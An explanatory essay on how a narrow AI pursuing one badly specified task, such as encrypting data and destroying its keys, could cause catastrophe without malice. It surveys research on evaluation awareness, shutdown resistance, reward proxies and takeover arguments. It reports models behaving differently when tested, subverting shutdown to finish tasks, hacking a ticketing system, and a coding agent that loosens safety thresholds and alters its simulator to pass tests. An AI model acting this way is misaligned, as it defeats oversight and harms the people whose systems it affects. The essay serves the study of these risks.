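# Catastrophe from narrow AI systems that pursue a single task without self-awareness or malice

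## The scenario and the terms needed to assess it

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers a kind of accident in which the machine is neither conscious nor hostile. A very capable system pursues a single task with no defined stopping point and causes damage by doing it so thoroughly. A simple example involves encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with a secret number, the private key, can read it.

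Suppose a company instructs an AI system to ensure that no unauthorised person can read the data on any computer within its reach. The system is extremely good at getting into computers. The instruction doesn't limit whose computers it may enter, so it moves beyond the company's machines to those of suppliers, hospitals, banks and strangers, and encrypts whatever data it finds. It keeps no private key, because a thief could steal one. The task is now complete by the company's own measure, but nobody can read the data, including its owners. Nobody wanted this outcome, and the engineers who wrote the instruction are as horrified as the hospital staff.

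The story is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that one system can get into nearly every connected computer, that nobody stops it in time, and that no copy of the data survives out of its reach. These are strong assumptions, and any of them could be false. A reader who finds one of them absurd can start assessing the scenario there.

### Narrow ability and narrow purpose

"Narrow" can describe a system's abilities or the task someone has given it, and a system is often narrow in only one of these senses.

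A narrow system is very able in one domain and weak or useless outside it. The chess program on a phone will beat a grandmaster but cannot write a shopping list. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that IBM's earlier chess machine, Deep Blue, was not a superintelligence, because it was smart only within chess.

A general agent on a narrow task is a broadly capable AI model that acts on its own to complete one assignment, such as buying cinema tickets. The same model might also draft a contract or plan a holiday. The Washington Times (2025) reported an example from Google DeepMind researchers in which a system that has to get tickets for a sold-out show hacks the ticketing system to obtain seats that other people already hold.

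The encryption scenario could involve either kind of system, but the harm would arise differently. A specialised program that finds flaws in software cannot take the harm into account because it has no representation of hospitals. A general agent could explain, if asked, what happens to patients when a hospital loses its records, but it may still go ahead because the task gives that harm no weight. To prevent the harm, an operator can tell the general agent in plain words to leave hospitals alone, though it may not comply, whereas the specialised program needs a built-in boundary.

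In both versions the system has a fixed objective, which is a measure that designers or users give it to optimise and that it does not revise to match what they meant. A satellite navigation device set to "fastest route" minimises travel time, so it will choose a motorway over a slower coastal road even if the driver wanted a scenic drive.

A side effect is a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. When the same navigation device sends thousands of cars down a quiet residential street, the noise and fumes are side effects because its objective counts only minutes of travel. Side effects can be any size, and in the encryption story they include the loss of the world's medical records, because the security task is scored only on whether unauthorised people can read them.

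Catastrophe means harm on the scale of civilisation. A lasting loss of electricity, payments and food distribution across most of the world would be a catastrophe, whereas a power cut that closes a city for a day would not. Extinction and permanent collapse are the extreme cases. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (2018) count only outcomes that bring human extinction or the end of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses separately how a local failure becomes a global catastrophe and how a catastrophe becomes an existential outcome. Under the broader definition, the encryption story could be a catastrophe even if almost everyone survived. Under Turchin and Denkenberger's, it would then count only if civilisation failed to recover.

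### Earlier versions of the idea

The best-known precursor to this scenario is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom used to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that such a machine might come about if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then start turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

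The encryption story has the same mistake and good intentions as Bostrom's scenario, but not the superintelligence. Bostrom's machine has a single purpose and general ability far beyond any person's, and he adds that it would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He mentioned that superintelligence confined to one domain was also worth exploring, but concentrated on the general kind.

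*Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, published in The Conversation, gives a more everyday example. A spam filter has the task of reducing the number of spam messages people receive. If it became intelligent and powerful, it could find more effective ways to do this, such as having all the spammers killed, shutting down the entire internet, or ensuring that nobody is left to send or receive anything. The article attributes the problem to how much human instructions leave unsaid. A person told to "filter out the spam" understands that this doesn't permit killing everyone, but a machine follows the instruction as its makers wrote it.

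That diagnosis applies almost unchanged to the encryption story, since "protect the data" normally includes "so that its owners can go on using it". The rest of the spam filter story does not apply. In the article, the filter hides its dangerous tendencies while it is weak and assures everyone that all is well, because it cannot reach its goal once someone has switched it off. The encrypting system never reasons about its own survival or lies.

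A related puzzle also involves encryption. The essay *AI safety mindset* discusses a suggestion by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that a drive to compress sensory data better would lead an AI to do science and create art. Both activities do help with compression. But a system would score highest by setting up sources that encrypt trivial data, all zeros or all ones, so that it looks like noise, and then reveal the key, which lets a huge mass of data shrink to almost nothing. Here the key is revealed and nobody loses anything, but the cases are similar because what maximises the objective differs from what the objective brought to mind.

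Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* described a narrow AI that acts on "a poorly articulated goal", gives far too much or too little weight to one consideration, and makes sweeping changes before anyone can react. The article expected that people could contain such an event, though only just, and treated speed as at least as serious a concern as power. Its precedent was a program that Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released in 1988 to measure the size of the internet. The program copied itself onto thousands of machines and disrupted them for days. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) compared this sort of hazard to weeds, which do great damage to a field without intending harm, and used the name for low-level algorithms that go rogue and could choke off the internet.

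### Where the scenario sits among AI risks

Turchin and Denkenberger tried to place every AI catastrophe they could find on a single grid. Its rows rank AI systems by power, and the order is also roughly chronological because they expect more powerful systems to arrive later. The first group is narrow AI, which covers the systems that existed at the time of writing, followed by "robotic brains" such as those of self-driving cars and autonomous drones. The second is "young AI", which ranges from human-level systems to one that has escaped its makers and is hiding. The last is mature AI, which has taken over the Earth or spread beyond it.

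The columns record whose agency brings the catastrophe about:

- People cause some catastrophes themselves, by error, by deliberate attack, or by accepting a small chance of disaster for the sake of profit.
- Errors and bugs in the AI cause others.
- Others arise between an AI and the people around it. Its goals may have nothing to do with human values, it may misread those values, or it may faithfully serve malevolent people.
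- Several agents can produce a disaster together that none of them would choose, as in an arms race.
- The last columns need no agent at all. A system that only answers questions gives advice that looks good and is bad, or there is no AI at hand to prevent some other disaster.

The paper sorts by agency to show whether prevention should aim at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI. It also acknowledges that real accidents usually combine errors on several levels, from lax regulation to a careless operator, though most have one main contributor.

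The encryption story does not fit neatly into one cell of the grid. If a narrow system is responsible, the closest match is human error in the top row, where the example is an accident in critical infrastructure. The story could also fit the column for AI errors, which includes self-improving ransomware. A general agent belongs under "non-aligned AI", but that column is empty until the "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI rebels against its creators. The example there is an AI that kills humans for world domination, and the paperclip maximiser appears several rows further down. A capable, single-minded agent with no thought of rebellion would fall in the blank part of the column, though the cells hold only "iconic examples", so a blank does not mean that a case was considered impossible.

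Turchin and Denkenberger call the related risks of narrow AI viruses "underexplored". They mean programs more sophisticated than existing ones but well short of full AI. Such viruses could adapt to many kinds of hardware and might have superhuman skill at finding vulnerabilities or writing deceptive emails, but they could not improve themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that one of them would cause extinction by striking a single kind of target. Unlike the encryption story, in which nobody sets out to build a weapon, their worst case starts with somebody building a virus to wreck an enemy's infrastructure, and the virus later hits the whole world, perhaps by accident.

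### How it differs from an AI takeover

The two scenarios are easy to confuse because both end with people shut out of things they depend on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the takeover argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that the models they use to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve. The argument is that some of these systems seek power and eventually disempower roughly all of humanity, permanently. Carlsmith says this is only one version of the worry.

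The encrypting system does not seek power or end up with any. It does not reason about what it could gain by controlling people, and it has no use for the computers once it has locked them. It also has no hidden plan, and anyone who checked its activity records in time might see exactly what it was doing at every step.

This means the scenario does not depend on a contested premise. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), classic forms of the takeover argument rely on the strong general claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue their values so far that success would be permanently and existentially catastrophic. The encryption scenario requires only one system with one badly specified task, so a person who rejects the claim about power-seeking can still take the scenario seriously. However, it is harder to explain how the system would get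 past human defences. Someone who imagines a superintelligence can suppose that it outwits any obstacle, but a system without a strategy would have to overcome every defence through technical skill alone. It would not, for example, persuade a technician to leave it plugged in.

The border between this scenario and a takeover is not perfectly sharp, especially for general agents. According to the same paper, a leading theorem about power-seeking treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so even someone who only wants to help humanity may seek it. An agent that collects passwords so that it can encrypt more machines gains power in this sense. The case would start to turn into something like a takeover if the agent defended its access against people trying to withdraw it, or hid its actions so that it could continue.

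### The questions an assessor must answer

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes other work on AI catastrophe for focusing on whether such outcomes are conceivable and offering little that anyone could act on. The criticism also applies to the encryption scenario, which is easy to imagine. Assessing it requires splitting it into questions that evidence can answer, and their order matters because the answer to one can limit all those after it. A system that cannot break into many kinds of computer will not do worldwide damage, whatever its objective. If people can restore the data within a week, the event is probably not a catastrophe, however far it spread.

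1. What must the system be able to do, and does any of it require self-awareness, in the sense of a model of itself and its situation?
2. How does an ordinary instruction lead to a destructive act, and have real AI agents behaved in this way?
3. How far could the damage spread before somebody stopped it?
4. Could anyone recover the data afterwards?
5. How bad would the remaining loss be, and would it amount to a catastrophe?
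6. What changes, if anything, because no person or system intended the harm?
7. Which safeguards would interrupt the sequence, and at which stage?

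## Which abilities the system needs, and whether self-awareness is one

A system needs three abilities to encrypt the data on most of the world's connected computers. It has to find security weaknesses, because computers normally block outsiders from rewriting their files. It has to work on very many machines without a person approving each step. It also has to adapt its methods, because an attack that works on a family laptop will often fail on a hospital scanner or a bank's servers, which run different software.

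A system that lacks one of these abilities causes a smaller accident. If it cannot find weaknesses, it stays on the machines its owner gave it access to, though it could still ruin the owner. If it cannot work at scale, it reaches about as many machines as a human intruder would. If it cannot adapt, it locks every computer of one type and leaves the rest running. Turchin and Denkenberger's doubts about viruses that attack a single kind of target would then apply. Adapting may be the hardest of the three, because each unfamiliar machine is a new problem.

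None of the abilities on this list obviously requires self-awareness. But people use that word for at least four different things, and the scenario relates to each differently.

### Four meanings of "self-aware"

The first meaning of self-awareness is conscious experience, such as the pain a person feels on touching a hot stove. A smoke alarm reacts to fire but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Encryption works the same way whether or not the system doing it feels anything. In *Here’s Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, the consciousness researcher Tamlyn Hunt points out that a nuclear bomb can kill millions of people without being conscious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends this point to systems that plan, and argues that a completely unconscious system could still detect when people are overseeing it and change its behaviour accordingly.

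*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that consciousness does matter. It claims that an AI with good grounds for believing itself non-conscious would be safer, because it would have less reason to object to orders that seem to hurt it. It also argues that an AI that believed itself conscious could conclude that morality always favours AI over people, even if that meant killing everyone. This may be a concern for systems that reason about ethics. However, the argument depends on what the system believes about itself, so a system without such beliefs could not reach that conclusion even if it had experiences.

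The second meaning of self-awareness is having a model of oneself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could describe their own habits, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without explicit training to do so. The encrypting system needs a record of which machines it has finished, which is much simpler than a model of its own habits. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps track of its position and the rooms it has cleaned, and few people would call it self-aware.

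The third meaning is knowledge of one's situation, such as whether a task is real or a test. Researchers often group this with the second meaning as "situational awareness". The encrypting system needs to know a lot about the computers it enters but nothing about its own circumstances.

The fourth ability is strategic awareness, Carlsmith's term for understanding what power would achieve. It would matter if the system first took over data centres so that it could encrypt more later. A system that just moves from one machine to the next doesn't need it.

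| Property or ability | Does the encryption scenario need it? | What its presence would change |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | No | Possibly how people ought to treat the system, but not what it can do |
| Model of itself | No, beyond simple record-keeping | The system could reason about its own shutdown |
| Knowledge of its situation | No | Tests before release could become less reliable |
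| Strategic awareness | No | The accident could turn into an attempt to gain or keep power |
| Finding weaknesses | Yes | The damage could go beyond the owner's machines |
| Acting at scale | Yes | The damage could outrun human review |
| Adapting to different machines | Yes | The damage could cross from one type of computer to others |

### Whether models recognise tests

Test recognition, in the third row, plays no part in the encryption itself, but it could help explain why nobody caught the problem. Before releasing a model, developers look for dangerous behaviour by placing it in artificial situations. A general agent that recognised such a test could leave strangers' computers alone during the test and enter them later.

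In 2026 several groups measured how well models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 746 records of AI sessions of both kinds. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for sessions in which an AI agent carried out a task.

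Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examines the internal activity of six models with publicly available weights. Using that activity, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The models therefore carry information about whether a prompt is a test, though this result alone does not show that they use it.

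Evidence about behaviour is less clear. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The direction of the effect varies. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, researchers at the AI company OpenAI, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that they could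 match tests to real cases only roughly.

Two forum posts about models from Anthropic, another AI company, suggest that the link between recognition and behaviour is getting stronger. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on the company's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal readings tied the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor,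 Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

For a general agent, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures.

The encryption scenario still does not require situational awareness. A specialised program with no concept of testing could pass a test simply because the test was too small. If the laboratory network has ten computers and the program secures all ten, the engineers will record a success without learning what the program would do on a network with no boundary.

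A system could also do harm because it misjudges its situation. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it treats its actions there as having no consequences. An agent that mistook a hospital's computers for part of a simulation could lock them for the same reason, and the cause would be too little situational awareness.

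### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts hacking as an advanced capability, so the encrypting system probably meets the first condition. A system meets the planning condition if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objective. Strategic awareness depends on how much of the world that model covers. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans.

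In Carlsmith's argument, capability makes the system's actions matter. Planning and strategic awareness give it a reason to work against people who get in its way and to seek power, which helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He grants in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison, although they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

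The encrypting system falls somewhere between the virus and the strategist. It may plan as AlphaGo does, with a model that covers only computers and files. It might not need even that if it had learned good enough responses to each kind of machine. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022. Those figures do not cover accidents without power-seeking, so they are not estimates for the encryption scenario.

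One reply to Carlsmith accepts his three properties but denies that a machine must have all of them. People and institutions make plans and understand power very well, so whoever runs a capable system could supply the planning and awareness it lacks. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, was sophisticated and destructive, but people gathered the intelligence, chose the target and planned the attack. Similarly, in a variant of Bostrom's paperclip story, a person who wants power could direct a brilliant but unreflective production system, hide it from inspectors and extend its reach, and the result might be as bad as in the original.

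A defender of Carlsmith can fairly answer that the person and the machine together meet all three conditions, so the argument stands if "the system" includes both. But whether the system includes a person matters in practice, because police and courts can restrain a person, people who coordinate with machines leave traces, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

The reply fits the encryption scenario only after some adjustment, because Stuxnet and the altered paperclip story both involve somebody who intends to do harm or gain from it. In an accident, the institution instead contributes ordinary conditions, such as a password that gives access to too many systems, permission to run overnight, or a network link to suppliers that nobody has reviewed. A manager may also dismiss the first alerts as minor startup problems. These conditions can partly substitute for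 a strategy. But when the system meets a defence it cannot handle, nobody is trying to help it get past, which is a reason to expect accidents of this kind to stop earlier than attacks.

### Whether such a system would be easy to switch off

The main objection to the scenario is that a system without a model of itself has no reason to care whether it keeps running, so people should be able to turn it off as soon as they notice the damage. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* supports the first part of this objection. It argues that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, while AI systems did not evolve that way and can be intelligent without any urge to survive or dominate. Carlsmith supports the second part. He writes that systems that don't seek power may do a lot of harm but will not try to keep the power they have when people intervene, and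 he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain them.

In many cases, the company running a system will be able to stop it. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It could do this because no other company ran the model.

The first step has a gap, because a system may resist shutdown to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that some models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced such behaviour in one model to the same cause, and found that it stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. This lends some support to the objection, but the remedy depends on someone remembering to give that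 instruction.

The second step is weaker, because a switch is useful only if somebody can use it in time, it reaches every part of the system, and the people in charge are willing to press it.

The most obvious difficulty is having enough time to intervene. Vold and Harris (2021) argue in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that a system even experts cannot predict or interpret could run amok before anyone can stop it. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". If a system locks a thousand computers a minute and its operators need an hour to notice and agree on a response, it will have locked 60,000 computers without ever resisting them, and turning it off will not unlock any. Speed stops mattering if the operator caps the number of machines the system may change in an hour, or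 if a person has to approve each new network.

A program can also survive attempts to shut it down by copying itself, which requires no self-model. If it is running separately on 10,000 computers and defenders shut down 99.9% of the copies, the ten that remain can spread again. Computer viruses outlast attempts to remove them in this way. This does not apply when every copy relies on one central server or runs in a single company's data centre, because the owner can then stop them all together.

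People may also hesitate to turn the system off because they depend on it. If the system encrypting files also checks the logins of doctors and bank staff, turning it off is certain to disrupt their work immediately, while the damage it is doing may still look like a glitch. A hospital with a tested fallback can turn the system off on suspicion alone. In the encryption story, dependence probably matters only in the first few hours, since a security service has little left to protect once nobody can read the data.

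Speed, numerous copies and people's dependence on a system can therefore make it hard to stop even if it does not resist, but a system that resists is more dangerous because it looks for a way around each new defence. A fast, widely copied program without a strategy will not respond to the defenders' plans, so they can study it, rehearse a shutdown and expect the same plan to keep working.

### Whether narrow systems still matter

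In their 2021 chapter, Vold and Harris could describe existing AI as limited to particular domains. The most capable systems of 2026 are general, so it is reasonable to ask whether narrow ones are still a concern.

The case for ignoring narrow systems rests mostly on general models' ability to adapt. A general model can read the manual for an unfamiliar machine, write new software for it and work out why the first attempt failed, whereas a narrow system must already have learned something close to the problem. If the scenario requires a system that can cope with almost every kind of computer in the world, a general model seems easier to build than a narrow one that can do this. Carlsmith also expects pressure in this direction, because planning and strategic awareness are useful for many tasks and may be by-products of making systems more sophisticated.

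However, he points out that many tasks do not seem to need either property, and that specialisation has its own benefits. Vold and Harris, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that narrow systems could pose an existential risk if they became more sophisticated, gained more power to change the world directly, and worked against human interests in a critical enough domain. Their examples are stock markets and military decisions. Computer security is a plausible addition, since both depend on it.

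A system's size also affects how easily it can be stopped. A small specialised program can run on the computers it enters, so it can leave copies of itself there. The leading general models need far more hardware, which usually keeps them in data centres where an operator can cut them off. The more adaptable systems are therefore often easier to stop, although smaller open-weight models weaken this protection because anyone can download and run them.

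The encryption scenario now seems more likely to start with a general agent given a narrow task than with a specialised program, though the specialised program would be harder to recall. The general agent may well have a model of itself and some knowledge of its situation, because these come with that kind of model. It does not need them to lock the files, and having them does not ensure that it will consider whether it should.

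## How an ordinary instruction can lead to a destructive act

Companies routinely and reasonably ask their security teams to keep outsiders away from data. Such a request ends in disaster only if something connects it to the act that does the damage. In the encryption story, that act is destroying the private keys, because encryption does little harm while the owners can still unlock their files.

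### Three routes to the same act

A system may destroy the keys because its objective directly rewards their absence, which is literal fulfilment. It may destroy them as a means to something else the objective rewards. It may also destroy them as a side effect that does not affect its score.

The system in the original story fulfils its instruction literally, because it earns points for secrecy and scores higher without keys. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), which sets out to debunk such scenarios, quotes several older examples. In one, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a network learns from photographs to recognise smiling faces, and a powerful AI that relies on it fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Each picture counts as a success because the network classifies it the same way as a smiling person.

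Suppose the encryption in this story is a means to the system's goal, because the company scores the system on the number of break-ins to its own network. Attackers often work from computers they have taken over, so permanently locking strangers' computers would lower that number, while the loss of the strangers' data would have no direct effect on it. Loosemore quotes a well-known warning of this type by Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that an advanced AI "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". Omohundro thought that such behaviour follows simply from having goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) calls this idea instrumental convergence, and lists survival, self-improvement and keeping one's final goal intact among the means that serve a wide range of goals. The security system doesn't need to pursue any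 of these if it finds one means that works for its task.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, warns that even a system designed only to answer questions in one domain could become extremely dangerous if it tried to get more computing power at any cost. He also mentions systems that never quite finish a task because they keep rechecking their work. A security system like that would keep entering new machines to check for copies of the data.

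Designers can make a means more attractive by rewarding it, and they may be tempted to do so because progress is easier to measure than success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates the effect with a small mathematical model. An agent can reach a goal worth M points, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also stay at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. If the stepping stone earns even a small reward, such as a twentieth of M per step, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. Similarly, a security system that earns a small bonus for each computer it brings under its control could keep taking over computers without protecting anything on them.

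Destruction can be a side effect of the task. Suppose the company scores the system only on how many drives it has encrypted by Friday, regardless of whether the keys survive. If its key storage fills up on Wednesday, the system keeps encrypting and loses the key to every drive it encrypts after that.

The hospital's loss of its records is a side effect in all these versions, but the keys play a different role in each, which affects how easily someone could prevent the damage. With the Friday deadline, even a slight reward for keeping the keys would prevent it, because nothing else in the task rewards getting rid of them. The system that counts break-ins would leave the keys alone if it had a better way to stop attackers. When secrecy itself is the score, someone has to change the score, because no arrangement that keeps a key can score as well as one that doesn't.

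### A million records

Suppose the system looks after 1,000,000 records, and its objective is to minimise the number that outsiders can read. It has three options. Tighter access rules leave 5 records exposed. Encrypting everything and keeping the keys leaves 1 exposed, because someone could still obtain a key. Encrypting everything and destroying the keys leaves none.

| Option | Records outsiders can read | Records owners can read | Original score | Score with a reward of 0.00001 per record owners can read |
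|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter access | 5 | 1,000,000 | −5 | 5 |
| Encrypt, keep the keys | 1 | 1,000,000 | −1 | 9 |
| Encrypt, destroy the keys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original score, destroying the keys does better than the next-best option by one record. A person would see a huge difference between the last two options, but their scores are nearly the same. The system can pick the worse one without hostility or exotic reasoning, just by comparing three numbers.

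*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general version of this result for an agent whose objective covers only some of the things people care about, in a world where getting more of one thing means having less of another. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final point, everything the objective leaves out will have fallen to its minimum, because the agent could trade away any remaining amount for a slightly higher score. This requires that such a trade is available. If the owners' access didn't reduce secrecy, removing it wouldn't raise the system's score, but here it leaves one record exposed, so removing it does.

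A designer who notices the problem can add a reward, w, for each record that its owner can still read. Keeping the keys then scores 1,000,000w − 1 and destroying them still scores 0, so keeping them scores higher whenever w is greater than one millionth. The last column of the table sets w to ten times that value, and destroying the keys drops from first place to last.

The size of w also matters. If w is one ten-millionth, the owners' access to all million records is worth only a tenth of a point, so the system still destroys the keys. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example of a restaurant agent whose objective combines the number of meals served with customer satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both, but for some ways of weighing them, its best plan is to give up satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as possible.

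A weight that works on one network can also fail on another. Suppose the designer sets w at one ten-thousandth, a hundred times what the example requires, and tests it on a network where keeping the keys exposes 1 record. On a leakier network of the same size, keeping the keys exposes 1,000 records. That would earn the system 100 points for the owners' access but lose it 1,000 for the exposed records, so it destroys the keys.

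Adding one small term fixes the example, but only because someone thought of it, and other failures remain possible. The owners can read their records but may not be able to change them, so a hospital could look up last year's blood tests but not enter today's. The system might also fill the disks with blank records, since each one that an owner can read adds another w.

People who find a gap like this tend to add a general safeguard, which can have a gap too. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a machine that makes chosen outcomes come true. The machine has a button for the user to press if they regret the outcome, and it gives an enormous penalty to any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a flaming beam falls and crushes them before they can press it. A security company might similarly deduct points from its system for every customer complaint.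 The system would lose no points if it had encrypted the complaints department's computers.

Longer instructions are only a limited help. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. Nobody could list all such exceptions in advance. People can work with incomplete instructions because a competent listener guesses what the speaker wants or asks for clarification, but a fixed objective allows for neither.

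### A theorem about missing information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to show mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that the difficulty is general. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, such as "Minimise the records that outsiders can read". A rule like "Never delete a key" is not consequentialist, because it forbids an action.

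Their model scores outcomes in two ways. The true reward gives each possible outcome a number from −1 to 1 according to what the designer really wants. An outcome can be the entire course of events that the agent observes. Nobody can write the true reward down in full, so the agent uses a proxy reward, which the designer might program by hand or derive from human feedback. After the designer fixes the proxy, the agent learns how the world works and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected proxy reward.

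To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there. The best average result such an agent can achieve is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of carrying on as before. The second agent knows the world perfectly but pursues an objective chosen without any information. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world to suit a score that has nothing to do with people. Its best average result is the "primordial value", which they expect to be close to zero. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic.

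In computer security, a program that changes settings at random will rarely get into anyone's computer, but a program that is extremely good at breaking in and optimises a random score could fill the world's disks with garbage.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

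A blackout is also an outage, so an agent that counts outages has some reason to prevent one. The scheme can still improve the agent's score if the count treats the collapse of the whole grid like one local shutdown, or if the collapse comes after the scoring period. A designer could correct either mistake. Marklund and colleagues write that designers can usually patch a reward function against a particular failure once someone has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list.

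Theorem 1 turns that claim into a lower limit on what the proxy must contain:

I ≥ D / a

I is the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy reward carries about the true reward. The letter a stands for attainability. For any one outcome, this is the average probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the highest such figure for any outcome. D measures the gap between the safety threshold T and a floor F, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

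D = T log₂(T / F) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T) / (1 − F))

If the proxy carries less information than D / a, the agent's average performance falls below the threshold.

A simplified case explains the division by a. Suppose a is one in a million, and imagine sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to favour safe outcomes within every group, and this takes about D bits per group.

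### How large the limit is

If the safety threshold is 0.5, the floor is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million, D is about 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a phone. If the designer collects the information by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer, each answer supplies at most one bit. The designer then needs at least 2.3 million answers, which a large company could afford to collect.

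The table shows how the limit changes with the inputs, keeping the threshold at 0.5.

| Floor | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| One in a million | One in a million | 9 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (0.29 gigabytes) |
| The chance of tossing 16 trillion heads in a row | One in a million | 8 billion billion bits (a million terabytes) |

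Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the limit by a thousand. Lowering the floor has much less effect because the limit depends on the floor's logarithm, so dividing the floor by 10,000 only about quadruples the limit. In the simplified case where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, the floor can be read as the share of outcomes that are safe. The alarming result therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extremely rare.

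Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The last row of the table shows the floor at which the formula would give a terabyte per outcome.

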